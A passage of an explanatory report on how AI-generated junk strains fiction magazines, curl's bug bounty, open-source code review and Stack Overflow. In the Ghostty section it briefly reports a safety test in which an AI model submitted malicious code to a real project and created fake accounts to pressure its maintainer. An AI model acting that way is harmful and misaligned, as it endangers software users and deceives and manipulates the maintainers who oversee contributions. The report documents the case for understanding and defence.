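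Clarkesworld could keep reading everything because most stories take very little time to reject. An editor can usually tell from a few paragraphs that the prose is flat or that nothing is happening, without finishing the story or checking anything. Short Story Rex (2026), a newsletter about short fiction, quotes an essay by Joe Sacksteder suggesting that overworked readers at literary magazines may give a submission only a minute or two before rejecting it. *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement!* (Steffen) reports that Diabolical Plots, another magazine with a limited submission period, received 1,797 stories in July 2025 and rejected 1,676 of them in the first round.

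If each rejection takes two minutes, Clarkesworld would need about 41 hours to reject the 1,233 submissions it received in an average month of 2025. Another 1,000 junk stories would add 33 hours. That is a heavy burden on a small staff, and Clarke said in 2023 that the flood had almost doubled the workload, but it is still feasible. A channel that needed two hours per submission would need 2,000 more hours for the same 1,000 stories. So the magazine never reached the point in Cao's model where checking stops being worthwhile.

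Editors also rarely have to decide whether a weak story came from a person or a model, because they reject it either way. Sheila Williams, who edits Asimov's, told Burke that every AI submission she had seen was dreadful.

### What the 2025 count shows

Clarkesworld's 14,805 submissions in 2025 averaged about 1,233 a month, roughly 130 a month more than in 2024. The total excludes AI-generated stories that led to bans. It includes suspicious stories, where Clarke thought a model had helped with the writing or translation but wasn't sure enough to ban anyone. The monthly average for suspicious stories also rose by roughly 130.

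Clarkesworld received an average of 1,103 submissions a month in 2024 and 1,233 in 2025, an increase of about 130. Suspicious submissions also rose by about 130 a month, so the number of other submissions stayed about the same. Both increases are approximate, and the true change in other submissions could be a couple of dozen a month either way, but the figures show no large net loss of these submissions between the two years.

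The submission counts are less informative about the period since ChatGPT's release. The 2024 average of 1,103 a month is almost the same as the 1,100 that Clarkesworld received before the flood, but it includes an unknown number of suspicious stories. If 100 a month were suspicious, other submissions had fallen by about 9%.

The total could also stay stable while experienced writers give up and beginners take their place. Honest submissions may have risen in 2025, if some of the stories Clarke judged suspicious came from honest authors, or fallen, if more AI-assisted stories passed as human. Clarke says senders are moving from fully generated stories to partly generated ones, which are presumably harder to recognise.

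Average quality should also fall if the best writers leave, as in Akerlof's market. In 2025, 179 stories reached Clarkesworld's second round, 20 fewer than the year before. Clarke says this is because editors, who are pickier than the first readers, did more of the first-round reading. His explanation is plausible, because by late January 2026 the magazine had accepted three more stories from 2025 than from 2024, with some decisions still to come. If many of its best writers had left, acceptances would probably have fallen. But accepted stories are such a tiny share of submissions that they provide almost no evidence about promising writers who aren't yet good enough to publish.

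Clarke runs the submission software, so he may well have the records to show how many of the people who submitted before November 2022 still do.

Two groups of writers are worse off in ways the count doesn't measure. Clarkesworld bans AI translation, so someone who writes a good story in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English can't submit it, even after checking every line. Clarke had also begun holding short submission periods for stories in other languages, with very good results, but dealing with AI submissions has taken up the time he needs to run them.

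The count also understates how much junk the magazine receives. Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024) put submissions at 1,500 to 2,500 a month, about half of them AI-generated. Clarke published the 2025 figures in late January 2026, so the 2026 figures are probably still some weeks away.

### AI stories that editors accepted

Editors who said that AI stories were obviously bad could only be talking about the ones they had recognised. In the summer of 2026, several magazines concluded that an author they had all published was using generative AI and several pen names. Solarpunk Magazine's *We Unknowingly Published AI Slop and We're Taking Accountability* reports that two of the author's stories had appeared in the same issue under different names. Translunar Travelers Lounge had published another in February. *TTL's Statement on AI Generated Stories* (2026) reports that the author had also sent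 the magazine several stories under different names during a single submission period.

Verifying authorship is therefore much harder for a story that an editor wants to buy. The editor can still judge its quality by reading it carefully, but can't tell from that who wrote it. Editors at different magazines had to pool their evidence to link the pen names. Each story that got through also crowded out an honest writer who could have had its place, though the number of places lost so far seems small.

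The magazines have mostly responded without adding barriers to submission. Apex Book Company's *AI Statement*, issued after Apex Magazine removed a story it suspected of AI assistance, promises tighter contracts and more internal review, but no detectors and no demands for notes or early drafts. OTHERSIDE, a magazine for queer writers, also refuses in its *Letter from the Editors* to make authors prove their identity or produce piles of drafts. Romie Stott, an editor at Strange Horizons, would rather let some cheats through than block people who should have got in.

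Translunar Travelers Lounge won't use detectors either, but its editors have begun looking into authors' publishing histories, which could hurt writers who have none. The editors warn that unpublished authors, translated authors, non-Western authors and those writing in a second language are already the most likely to face false accusations.

### Writers and editors in 2026

There is no survey of whether writers are giving up, and individual accounts are mixed. Short Story Rex reported in August 2026 that writers were upset about losing places to AI stories. Some had also become nervous about ordinary stylistic habits, such as using dashes or listing things in threes, in case an editor mistook their work for AI writing. Stott has heard the same two worries. Andrew Liptak, a journalist who also writes fiction, says in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (2026) that Clarkesworld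 is usually the first place he sends a finished story. None of these accounts identifies a writer who has stopped submitting because of junk submissions.

The evidence that people are leaving is stronger for editors than for authors. Julie Ann Dawson closed Bards and Sages, a small publisher of speculative fiction and role-playing games, after 22 years. Her health and day job contributed, but AI submissions finally drove her to close it, according to 404 Media's *Flood of AI-Generated Submissions ‘Final Straw’ for Small 22-Year-Old Publisher*. Lesley Conner, the editor-in-chief of Apex Magazine, writes in the magazine's October 2026 piece *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that she now feels she has to treat every author as a suspect. The discovery of the AI story made her seriously question whether the work was worth it, for the first time in 15 years of editing, and she expects the genre to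 lose good editors as well as good authors.

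## Security reports: curl and the end of its bug bounty

An editor can reject a weak story in a minute or two, but a false report of a security flaw can occupy several programmers for hours. Many companies and software projects invite security reports through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) and report it privately. Private reporting gives programmers time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it.

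curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, ran a bug bounty from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and other devices hold perhaps thirty billion copies. Reports arrived through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, and for many years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He considered the programme a success for most of its life, and closed it because of junk reports.

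### Why a false report takes hours

To check a report, curl's security team may have to read up on a network protocol, study the code, try to trigger the flaw and question the sender. In July 2025 the team had seven members, and Stenberg wrote that three or four of them spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all the time they had for the project that week.

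In late 2024 Stenberg still thought that a large share of bad reports was usually no problem, because the worst ones took only minutes to dismiss. He worried about the long, well-presented reports that were wrong. A detailed report used to suggest that its sender had studied the code, but people can now use AI to produce one without studying it. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 December 2025, one report that month ran to 736 lines.

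If fewer than one report in twenty is real, even 1.5 hours per report comes to at least 30 hours for each vulnerability found. An editor in Cao's model would at some point stop checking, but curl's team couldn't, because a real flaw among the false reports might endanger anyone who uses the software.

### The decline from late 2024

By about October 2024, the programme had received 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed nearly all the rest. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled and the confirmed share dropped below 5%. Stenberg says the decline began in the second half of 2024.

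Obvious AI output, which he estimated at about 20% of submissions in July 2025, explains only part of this drop. If the other 80% had been as good as before, about 12% of all reports would still have described real vulnerabilities, but only about 5% did. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other senders, who were better at hiding that they had used it.

Skilled researchers as a group kept finding real flaws at nearly the old rate while junk reports multiplied. The programme's total of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 73 in about October 2024 to 87 when it closed roughly 15 months later. That is just under one a month, compared with 1.1 a month before. A large exit of skilled researchers therefore seems unlikely, although the totals don't show whether the same people were reporting throughout.

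Some of the good reports also came from AI. curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) credits Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, with finding a flaw reported in August 2025. The following month Joshua Rogers, a researcher who uses AI tools, sent many accurate reports. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 19 September 2025 that most of the real problems in that week's reports were harmless, but that they led to a series of fixes. In his email of 13 December, he wrote that all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. According to a passage quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports.

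### Declarations, bans and ridicule

In May 2025 curl began asking people who filed reports whether they had used AI. Their answers couldn't separate good reports from bad ones, because Rogers and people who sent junk would both have to say yes, and a dishonest sender could say no. By the end of the year almost every report involved AI anyway.

Stenberg also banned people who sent junk, and HackerOne lowered a sender's reputation score when the team closed a report as invalid. These penalties only mattered to people with an account worth keeping, since newcomers could open another the next week. Stenberg felt that for each person he banned there were a thousand more.

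His third measure was public ridicule. He kept a public list of AI-generated junk reports, which had 21 entries by July 2025. It's FOSS (2026) quotes him defending ridicule as one of the better ways to teach people to report only flaws they understand and can reproduce. But many reporters use pseudonyms, and he believed that a lot of reporters sincerely thought they were helping. Neither group has much reason to fear a list of other people's mistakes. The list might scare off honest beginners, but nobody can measure how often that happens.

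People kept suggesting an entry fee, perhaps with a refund for valid reports. Stenberg turned this down because it would keep out some people with real findings, and because collecting and refunding small sums worldwide would add to the team's work.

### Taking away the money

That left the reward, which averaged $1,220 up to late 2024. A sender with a 1% chance of winning it could expect about $12 for a few minutes of prompting. In its notice about the change, reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project says bounties give people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

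Money was probably not the whole explanation. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply in the year before the bounty closed, while Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, saw no meaningful increase. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of it, but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

Only a small group of skilled researchers lost income. By late 2024 curl had paid 27 people, and the five who had earned more than two rewards each had received 69% of the money. Harry Sintonen, who earned the most, received $29,620 for 25 reports. Over five and a half years that is about $5,400 a year, which is useful but far below a salary for someone with his skills. A few people had declined the money. In July 2025 Stenberg expected to lose some professionals and thought curl might have to accept that. By January he believed that the best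 reporters would still come forward. Rogers thought ending the rewards was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

In terms of the earlier model, curl cut the reward for good and bad reports alike. This works if people send junk reports for the money and honest researchers mostly have other reasons, such as credit, curiosity or a wish to keep software safe, but it fails if the best researchers need paying.

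### What happened after January 2026

When curl stopped paying for security reports, it also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that the number of reports had gone down, although some junk had already reached the new inbox. Two weeks later the flow had largely stopped, but he couldn't tell how much of this was due to the end of payments and how much to the move. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team wanted, such as private notes and a way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

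The reports then returned in greater numbers and were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that junk had stopped being a problem by April, that nearly every report was prepared with AI, and that the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered.

| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to about October 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% |
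| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg (username bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Other projects' experience supports him. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-made reports had gone from obviously wrong to good about a month earlier, across all open-source projects (quoted in Willison, 2026). More than twenty projects confirmed the trend in an informal poll that Stenberg described in his email of 11 April 2026.

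One project's decision about rewards can't explain a change in so many places at once. Ending the bounty may well have reduced reports in February and may still keep some junk away, but better AI tools probably account for most of the improvement since March.

### Good reports that exhaust the team

A valid report takes more work to handle than a false one. Somebody has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and explain the flaw to users. Few reporters help with any of this.

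Until late 2024, curl received about 2.5 reports a month that identified a real problem, either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. By late May 2026, it was receiving more than one report a day in total. For much of 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs, and in the spring some 15% described vulnerabilities. At one report a day, that makes about 17 real problems a month, roughly seven times the earlier rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on them. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

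Although hardly any of these reports were junk, they also crowded out other honest contributors. In an email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg mentioned an apology to people whose code changes he hadn't reviewed because security reports had kept him busy. The release later that month fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* notes that one of them dated from 2001.

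curl then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. The maintainers rested and worked through some of the waiting code changes. They feared an avalanche on reopening, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them valid, according to Stenberg's email of 8 August 2026. The quiet didn't last. By October he was describing another flood, with every key maintainer close to the limit of what they could handle.

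Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The team doesn't ignore minor flaws, Stenberg explains in the posts around *curl on OSS-Scanner*, because if curl refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, the finder can appeal and someone else will list it. The team has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, however, so its newest confirmation rates are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

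### Stronger models for open-source projects

AI companies have offered to help projects like curl find flaws. Tsai records that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave open-source projects access to the company's latest model through the Linux Foundation. A first scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model found one low-severity vulnerability. In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI. This produced 22 issues, and the team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote his email of 12 June.

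In late October curl joined OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source code. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but no user had ever run into most of them. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

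The team can't ignore AI reports, because some of them describe serious flaws. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic had used the same tool to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team brought its next release forward to fix it and 21 lesser vulnerabilities, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). By mid-October, the vulnerabilities published across curl's 2026 releases added up to nearly 70, compared with roughly one a month during most of the bounty's life.

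### Other bounties

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to an InfoWorld report quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund gave 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project that fixed the flaw. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, explains in its notice that AI had made discovery faster and that projects' capacity to fix flaws had not kept up, but does not complain of false reports.

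The pause ended rewards at projects that hadn't asked for it. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project's bounty, which began in 2016, depended on the fund. HackerOne had seen no meaningful rise in reports to Node, so Node's researchers lost their pay because of a problem that had mostly arisen elsewhere.

HackerOne has since joined an OpenAI-funded programme that Sherrets and Singh describe in *Patch the Planet*. Security experts check what the AI finds, prepare a tested fix and only then contact the project. This moves most of the work of verification from the volunteers to the people reporting the flaw. But the programme chooses the projects and works through partner researchers, so it does little for an unknown person who has found a flaw alone. GitHub has also changed its bounty, which has had a new reward structure since 27 July and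 now runs alongside a VIP programme. It says it wants to reward deep, thoughtful research (GitHub, 2026).

### Whether the researchers left

Most people who still report flaws to curl have changed their tools. In autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent. Rogers seems to have kept reporting flaws without the reward, since curl's vulnerability records list one of his findings, made at Aisle Research, alongside others from 2026.

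Curl received far more reports of real flaws after it ended the bounty, which shows that it doesn't need one to learn about its flaws, but not that the earlier researchers stayed. AI made flaws easier to find at about the same time as the bounty ended, and most reports now come from people who have never written to the project before. Some of the earlier researchers may have left because they would no longer be paid, and others because scanners now find much of what they used to look for. Curl's advisories name each finder, so comparing those names with the 27 people it had paid by late 2024 would show how many of its best researchers are still reporting.

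## Code contributions: open-source projects that restrict outsiders

A contributor to an open-source project copies its code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the changes. Automated tests usually run within minutes. A reviewer then reads the changed lines and decides whether they solve a real problem, fit the design and avoid breaking anything the tests don't cover. The project has to maintain any code it merges, often long after the author has moved on.

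### Why maintainers reviewed weak first attempts

A newcomer's first pull request could easily take longer to review than the maintainer would have taken to write the code. Most newcomers also contributed very little. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Pinto and colleagues that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the commits. Maintainers helped newcomers anyway because a few stayed. LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, explains in its AI policy that maintainers would often review whatever they received because a submission showed interest from someone who might become a long-term contributor.

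Suppose that helping a newcomer takes three hours more than their code is worth, and that one newcomer in 50 becomes a maintainer who gives the project 300 hours. The expected return is six hours per person helped, so it makes sense to help everyone. Now suppose that for every real learner, four other people arrive who only relay a model's output, and reviewers can't tell them apart. The expected return falls to 1.2 hours per person, which is less than the three hours lost, so it no longer makes sense to help everyone, even though the queue contains as many future maintainers as before.

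People who relay a model's output learn little from a review. Lamb often receives what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting on a pull request, though he could prompt a model himself. De Icaza calls people who paste his comments into a chat session and send back the answer "promptsplainers", and says even an occasional one can enrage a maintainer. Mentors also learn less about the newcomer. A mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used to see from a patch what had confused its author and which decisions had been difficult, but AI now hides those signs.

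Some people send pull requests mainly to improve their job prospects. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, compares merged contributions to currency because recruiters look at GitHub profiles. Someone can ask a model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and send fixes, without ever using the software. Maintainers can't remove this incentive as curl could by ending payments for security reports, because it comes from employers who value merged code.

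### tldraw closes the door

tldraw, which makes software for building online whiteboards, announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, doesn't object to AI-written code and expects his team to use it. The pull requests that worried him looked good and passed the tests, and the team had merged some of them. Then he noticed that authors were ignoring the project's template, abandoning large changes and sending dozens of pull requests to other projects.

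Some outside contributions to tldraw tried to fix bugs that didn't exist. Ruiz had been using an AI script to turn his hasty notes into detailed bug reports, a few of which were wrong, and outsiders had run their own models on those reports. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) concludes that if code is easy to write and bad work looks just like good work, code from outsiders is probably worth less than nothing. Buyers in Akerlof's car market also can't tell good products from bad ones, but tldraw can now produce the goods itself. Latent Space reports that tldraw's maintainers prefer to run their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision).

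An honest newcomer can still report bugs and discuss designs at tldraw, but can't get code merged. Ruiz himself once contributed new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool. Its maintainers closed his first attempt, then worked through the design with him over several rounds before merging a new version. A newcomer to tldraw could do the same design work, but a maintainer would write the final code.

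The web browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026). The note-taking app Joplin still accepts code from long-term contributors but closes newcomers' pull requests unread. Replying to Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year asked whether they could continue.

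### Ghostty asks newcomers to get approval

Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts pull requests only from people a maintainer has vouched for. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released Vouch, the software that enforces this rule, in February 2026. He argues that projects now need to make trust explicit because the effort of contributing no longer filters out unqualified people (mitchellh, *Vouch*). Vouch keeps a list of approved usernames and can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Maintainers can also block people by "denouncing" them.

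To join the list, a newcomer to Ghostty fills in a short template in their own words, without AI, and waits for a maintainer to approve it. They don't need to know anyone at the project, but even people who contributed before the rule have to apply. This is easy for someone with a clear idea of what they want to change, but harder for someone who struggles to write English. The maintainer reads a paragraph instead of several hundred lines of code, which greatly reduces the work of dealing with a stranger.

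Projects can also import each other's lists, so a newcomer who has earned trust at one project may not have to start again at the next. But a mistaken denunciation could spread the same way.

Past good behaviour is also an imperfect guide to intent. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious releases in two major attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from already trusted developer accounts. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Reviewers must therefore now consider whether a model's contribution is malicious as well as whether its code works.

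### LLVM requires a responsible human

LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and check everything a model produces before requesting review. They must also label substantial AI-generated parts and be able to answer questions about the work. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. If a change would take more time to review than it is worth, maintainers can label it "extractive" and ask its author to make it smaller or more useful. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project managed without a formal rule against nuisance contributions until their number grew during 2025.

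This rule is a small burden on honest newcomers, who would have checked their work anyway. They may use AI to translate or edit their descriptions, which helps people who find English difficult. But they may not use it on "good first issues", the easy tasks that projects set aside for beginners, because a beginner who automates one learns nothing.

Reviewers can't see whether a sender has read the code. They have to ask, and a dishonest sender can have a model write the answer. So although LLVM's rule gives maintainers grounds for rejecting junk, it saves them less of the work of recognising it than Ghostty's does.

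### Godot and Click restrict AI itself

The Godot game engine project announced in 2026 that it would ban autonomous agents and "vibe coding" (having a model build software with little or no manual coding). It also requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before working on a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. The project expects newcomers to start with bug fixes and documentation, even if they are skilled programmers with a good feature in mind.

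Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, bans generative AI entirely, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). Bans this broad seem to be uncommon. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub had AI policies, and that 78% of those policies permitted AI-assisted work.

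A ban on AI use excludes honest people who use it well, and people who don't use it may still have to convince a maintainer that they don't. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop, and found 1,786 in 76 projects by the end of July 2026. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, and in 117 the only reason was that the code looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed half of the rejected pull requests within about six hours. Only 4% of contributors objected, which suggests that most of the judgements were right, but a wrongly accused newcomer might leave without objecting.

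### The controls GitHub added in 2026

GitHub now offers several of these restrictions as settings. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the code. In June, GitHub (2026) let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once and exempt people they trust. DataFusion's limit of three works this way. From the end of June, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2026), projects could also let only collaborators open issues, the posts in which users report bugs and suggest changes.

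These settings differ greatly in how they affect honest newcomers. Someone who has spent a week on one careful patch will hardly notice a limit of three patches, but can't submit the work if the project accepts code only from collaborators. If the project also restricts issues, they can't even report the bug. GitHub acknowledges in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can be hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

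The limit applies to each project or organisation separately, so it doesn't stop someone from sending one junk pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub is looking into controls that work across projects. It also plans automatic exemptions based on signs such as a previously merged pull request or account age, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The exemptions would save maintainers work, but a capable newcomer with a new account would have neither a merged pull request nor the account age to qualify.

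### How AI-made pull requests fare in review

Researchers have compared pull requests from AI agents with those from people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how agents fix slow software, found that agents' pull requests were approved less often, but that projects merged nearly all approved pull requests, whoever made them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at whether people or AI tools did the reviewing, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked how many pull requests received no review.

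| Measure | AI agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, in five projects | 41% | 80% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Approved by another account | 35% | 53% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Merged after approval | 95% | 96% | *Merged, Not Measured* |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% | *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* |
| Received no recorded review, early 2026 | about 12% | about 14% | *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* |

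The difference in approval could reflect worse code, reviewers' distrust, or the kind of people who use agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human-made ones from the same authors in the same projects. Differences between authors therefore can't fully explain the gap. Distrust of AI itself may not be the main reason either. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 239 practitioners said they cared whether a change was limited in scope, properly tested and backed by someone who answered questions. For newcomers, they put more weight on how the person participated in the review than on their profile.

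*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the median time to merge was shorter for agents' pull requests than for people's in every month it covered. This figure may not contradict maintainers' complaints, because it leaves out every pull request that a project rejected and measures elapsed time, which may have little to do with how long a reviewer worked. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. None of these studies directly measures how many hours reviewers spend on verification.

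Many agents probably work for a project's own team, so their results don't show how maintainers treat strangers who use AI. The studies also identify agents mostly by their accounts or other visible traces, so they miss people who submit AI-generated code as their own. Still, a merge rate of 41% is far higher than the 0.6% that Raskin and colleagues found for pull requests marked as slop.

### Whether newcomers are still arriving

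Afroz and colleagues examined 1.2 million pull requests to 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the first two years and used it to forecast 2025. That year, people who sent only one pull request to a project sent 5.8% more in total than forecast. This means there were also about 5.8% more of these people, so first-time contributors had not stopped coming.

The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% below the forecast, or roughly 40% instead of 50%. The rate for people who contributed more than once fell by only 3.5%. Although one-time contributors submitted more pull requests, their lower merge rate meant that the number merged was about 13% below what was expected.

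More junk submissions would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers having less time for good newcomers or less patience with them. The study has no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 could also have contributed. Newcomers who return for a second pull request no longer count as one-time contributors. If AI made capable newcomers more likely to return, the merge rate of the remaining one-time contributors would fall even if reviewers treated no one worse.

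*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) tracked issues labelled as suitable for beginners over four years. Newcomers consistently took on about 27% of them, but the share of their pull requests that projects merged fell from 61.9% to 42.2%. Projects also labelled far fewer such issues in the last year. Newcomers wrote longer descriptions over time, but neither length nor any other measured feature of a first submission was significantly linked to whether the project merged it.

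These figures fit crowding out and exclusion better than exit, because newcomers were still submitting. Rejection may lead to exit later. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had demotivated or discouraged them. A shortage of maintainers would take even longer to appear, since newcomers need time to become maintainers.

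AI also brings in honest people who previously couldn't contribute. For years, maintainers told users who wanted something fixed to send a patch, but few could write one. De Icaza says sending a patch has finally become realistic for SwiftTerm's users.

### Losing contact with users

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) describes a different threat, which would exist even if nobody sent junk pull requests. In its economic model, a developer builds software, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether to publish it. Publishing takes more work, such as writing documentation and fixing bugs. The developer's reward depends on how many people use the software directly, because those people read the documentation, report problems, spread its reputation and sometimes pay for services.

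Someone who builds software through an AI agent may not know which open-source packages the software contains. If a share *v* of users work through agents and give developers nothing in return, the reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its former level. AI also makes software cheaper to build, which encourages more people to develop it. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Koren and colleagues model a case where 70% of use goes through AI. Development becomes about 12% cheaper, which can offset a fall of about 11% in the reward per user, but that reward falls by 70%, and so does the number of published packages. With their parameter values, the formulas also imply that average quality falls by about 5% and that users are about 36% worse off, despite having better tools. To keep as many developers entering as before, each AI-assisted user would have to bring in at least 84% of the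 reward that a direct user does.

In the model, developers lose their reward because AI replaces contact between users and maintainers. That is closer to substitution, although it drives away the people who make the software rather than those who send them patches. It is not adverse selection, because users can recognise good software and tend to choose it. Developers of the best packages therefore have the strongest reason to keep publishing, unlike the owners of the best cars in Akerlof's market.

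Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reports that visits to the documentation fell about 40% from early 2023 and revenue almost 80%. Tailwind is an extreme case because it relied on its documentation to find customers. In the model, developers would keep entering at the old rate if at least 84% of their income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as salaries and grants.

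In the model, each package has a single developer, so it can't predict what happens when a project turns away outside code. But it suggests that what a project restricts matters. tldraw refuses patches but welcomes bug reports and discussion, which keep its maintainers in contact with users. A project that lets only collaborators open issues loses some of that contact.

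## Question-and-answer sites: Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where anyone can ask or answer programming questions. Its archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). New questions have almost stopped arriving since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of the evidence suggests that programmers are taking their questions to AI instead, though commentators often attribute the decline to junk driving out experts.

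### How the site rewards answers

Readers vote each answer up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Upvotes and acceptances earn the author reputation points, which the site displays beside their name. Users need 15 points to vote an answer up, 50 to comment and 125 to vote one down (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, 2026). Nobody pays the answerers, though some hope a high score will help them find a job.

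Readers who need an answer usually try the code in it anyway, so much of the checking takes little extra effort. But they can vote on an answer only after it is public, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead people before anyone corrects it.

### The ban and the strike

ChatGPT let people paste in a question and post a fluent answer within seconds, but many of these answers were wrong. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. (Later models are much more accurate.) Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The announcement received 5,249 more upvotes than downvotes, a record for the site where users discuss such rules.

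Enforcing the ban was harder because moderators, who are volunteers elected by other users, could rarely be certain whether a person or a model had written an answer. In 2023 the company told them to stop deleting answers and suspending people merely on suspicion of AI use, because it believed they were wrongly accusing too many honest users. The moderators thought this made the ban almost unenforceable. Scholtz and colleagues describe the instruction as a reversal of the ban, made without consulting the community.

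In a joint letter, 125 moderators announced that they would stop closing posts and handling reports of bad ones. The strike lasted from June until early August. Both sides thought they were protecting honest contributors. The company feared that these contributors would be excluded, while the moderators feared that junk would bury good answers.

### How far questions have fallen

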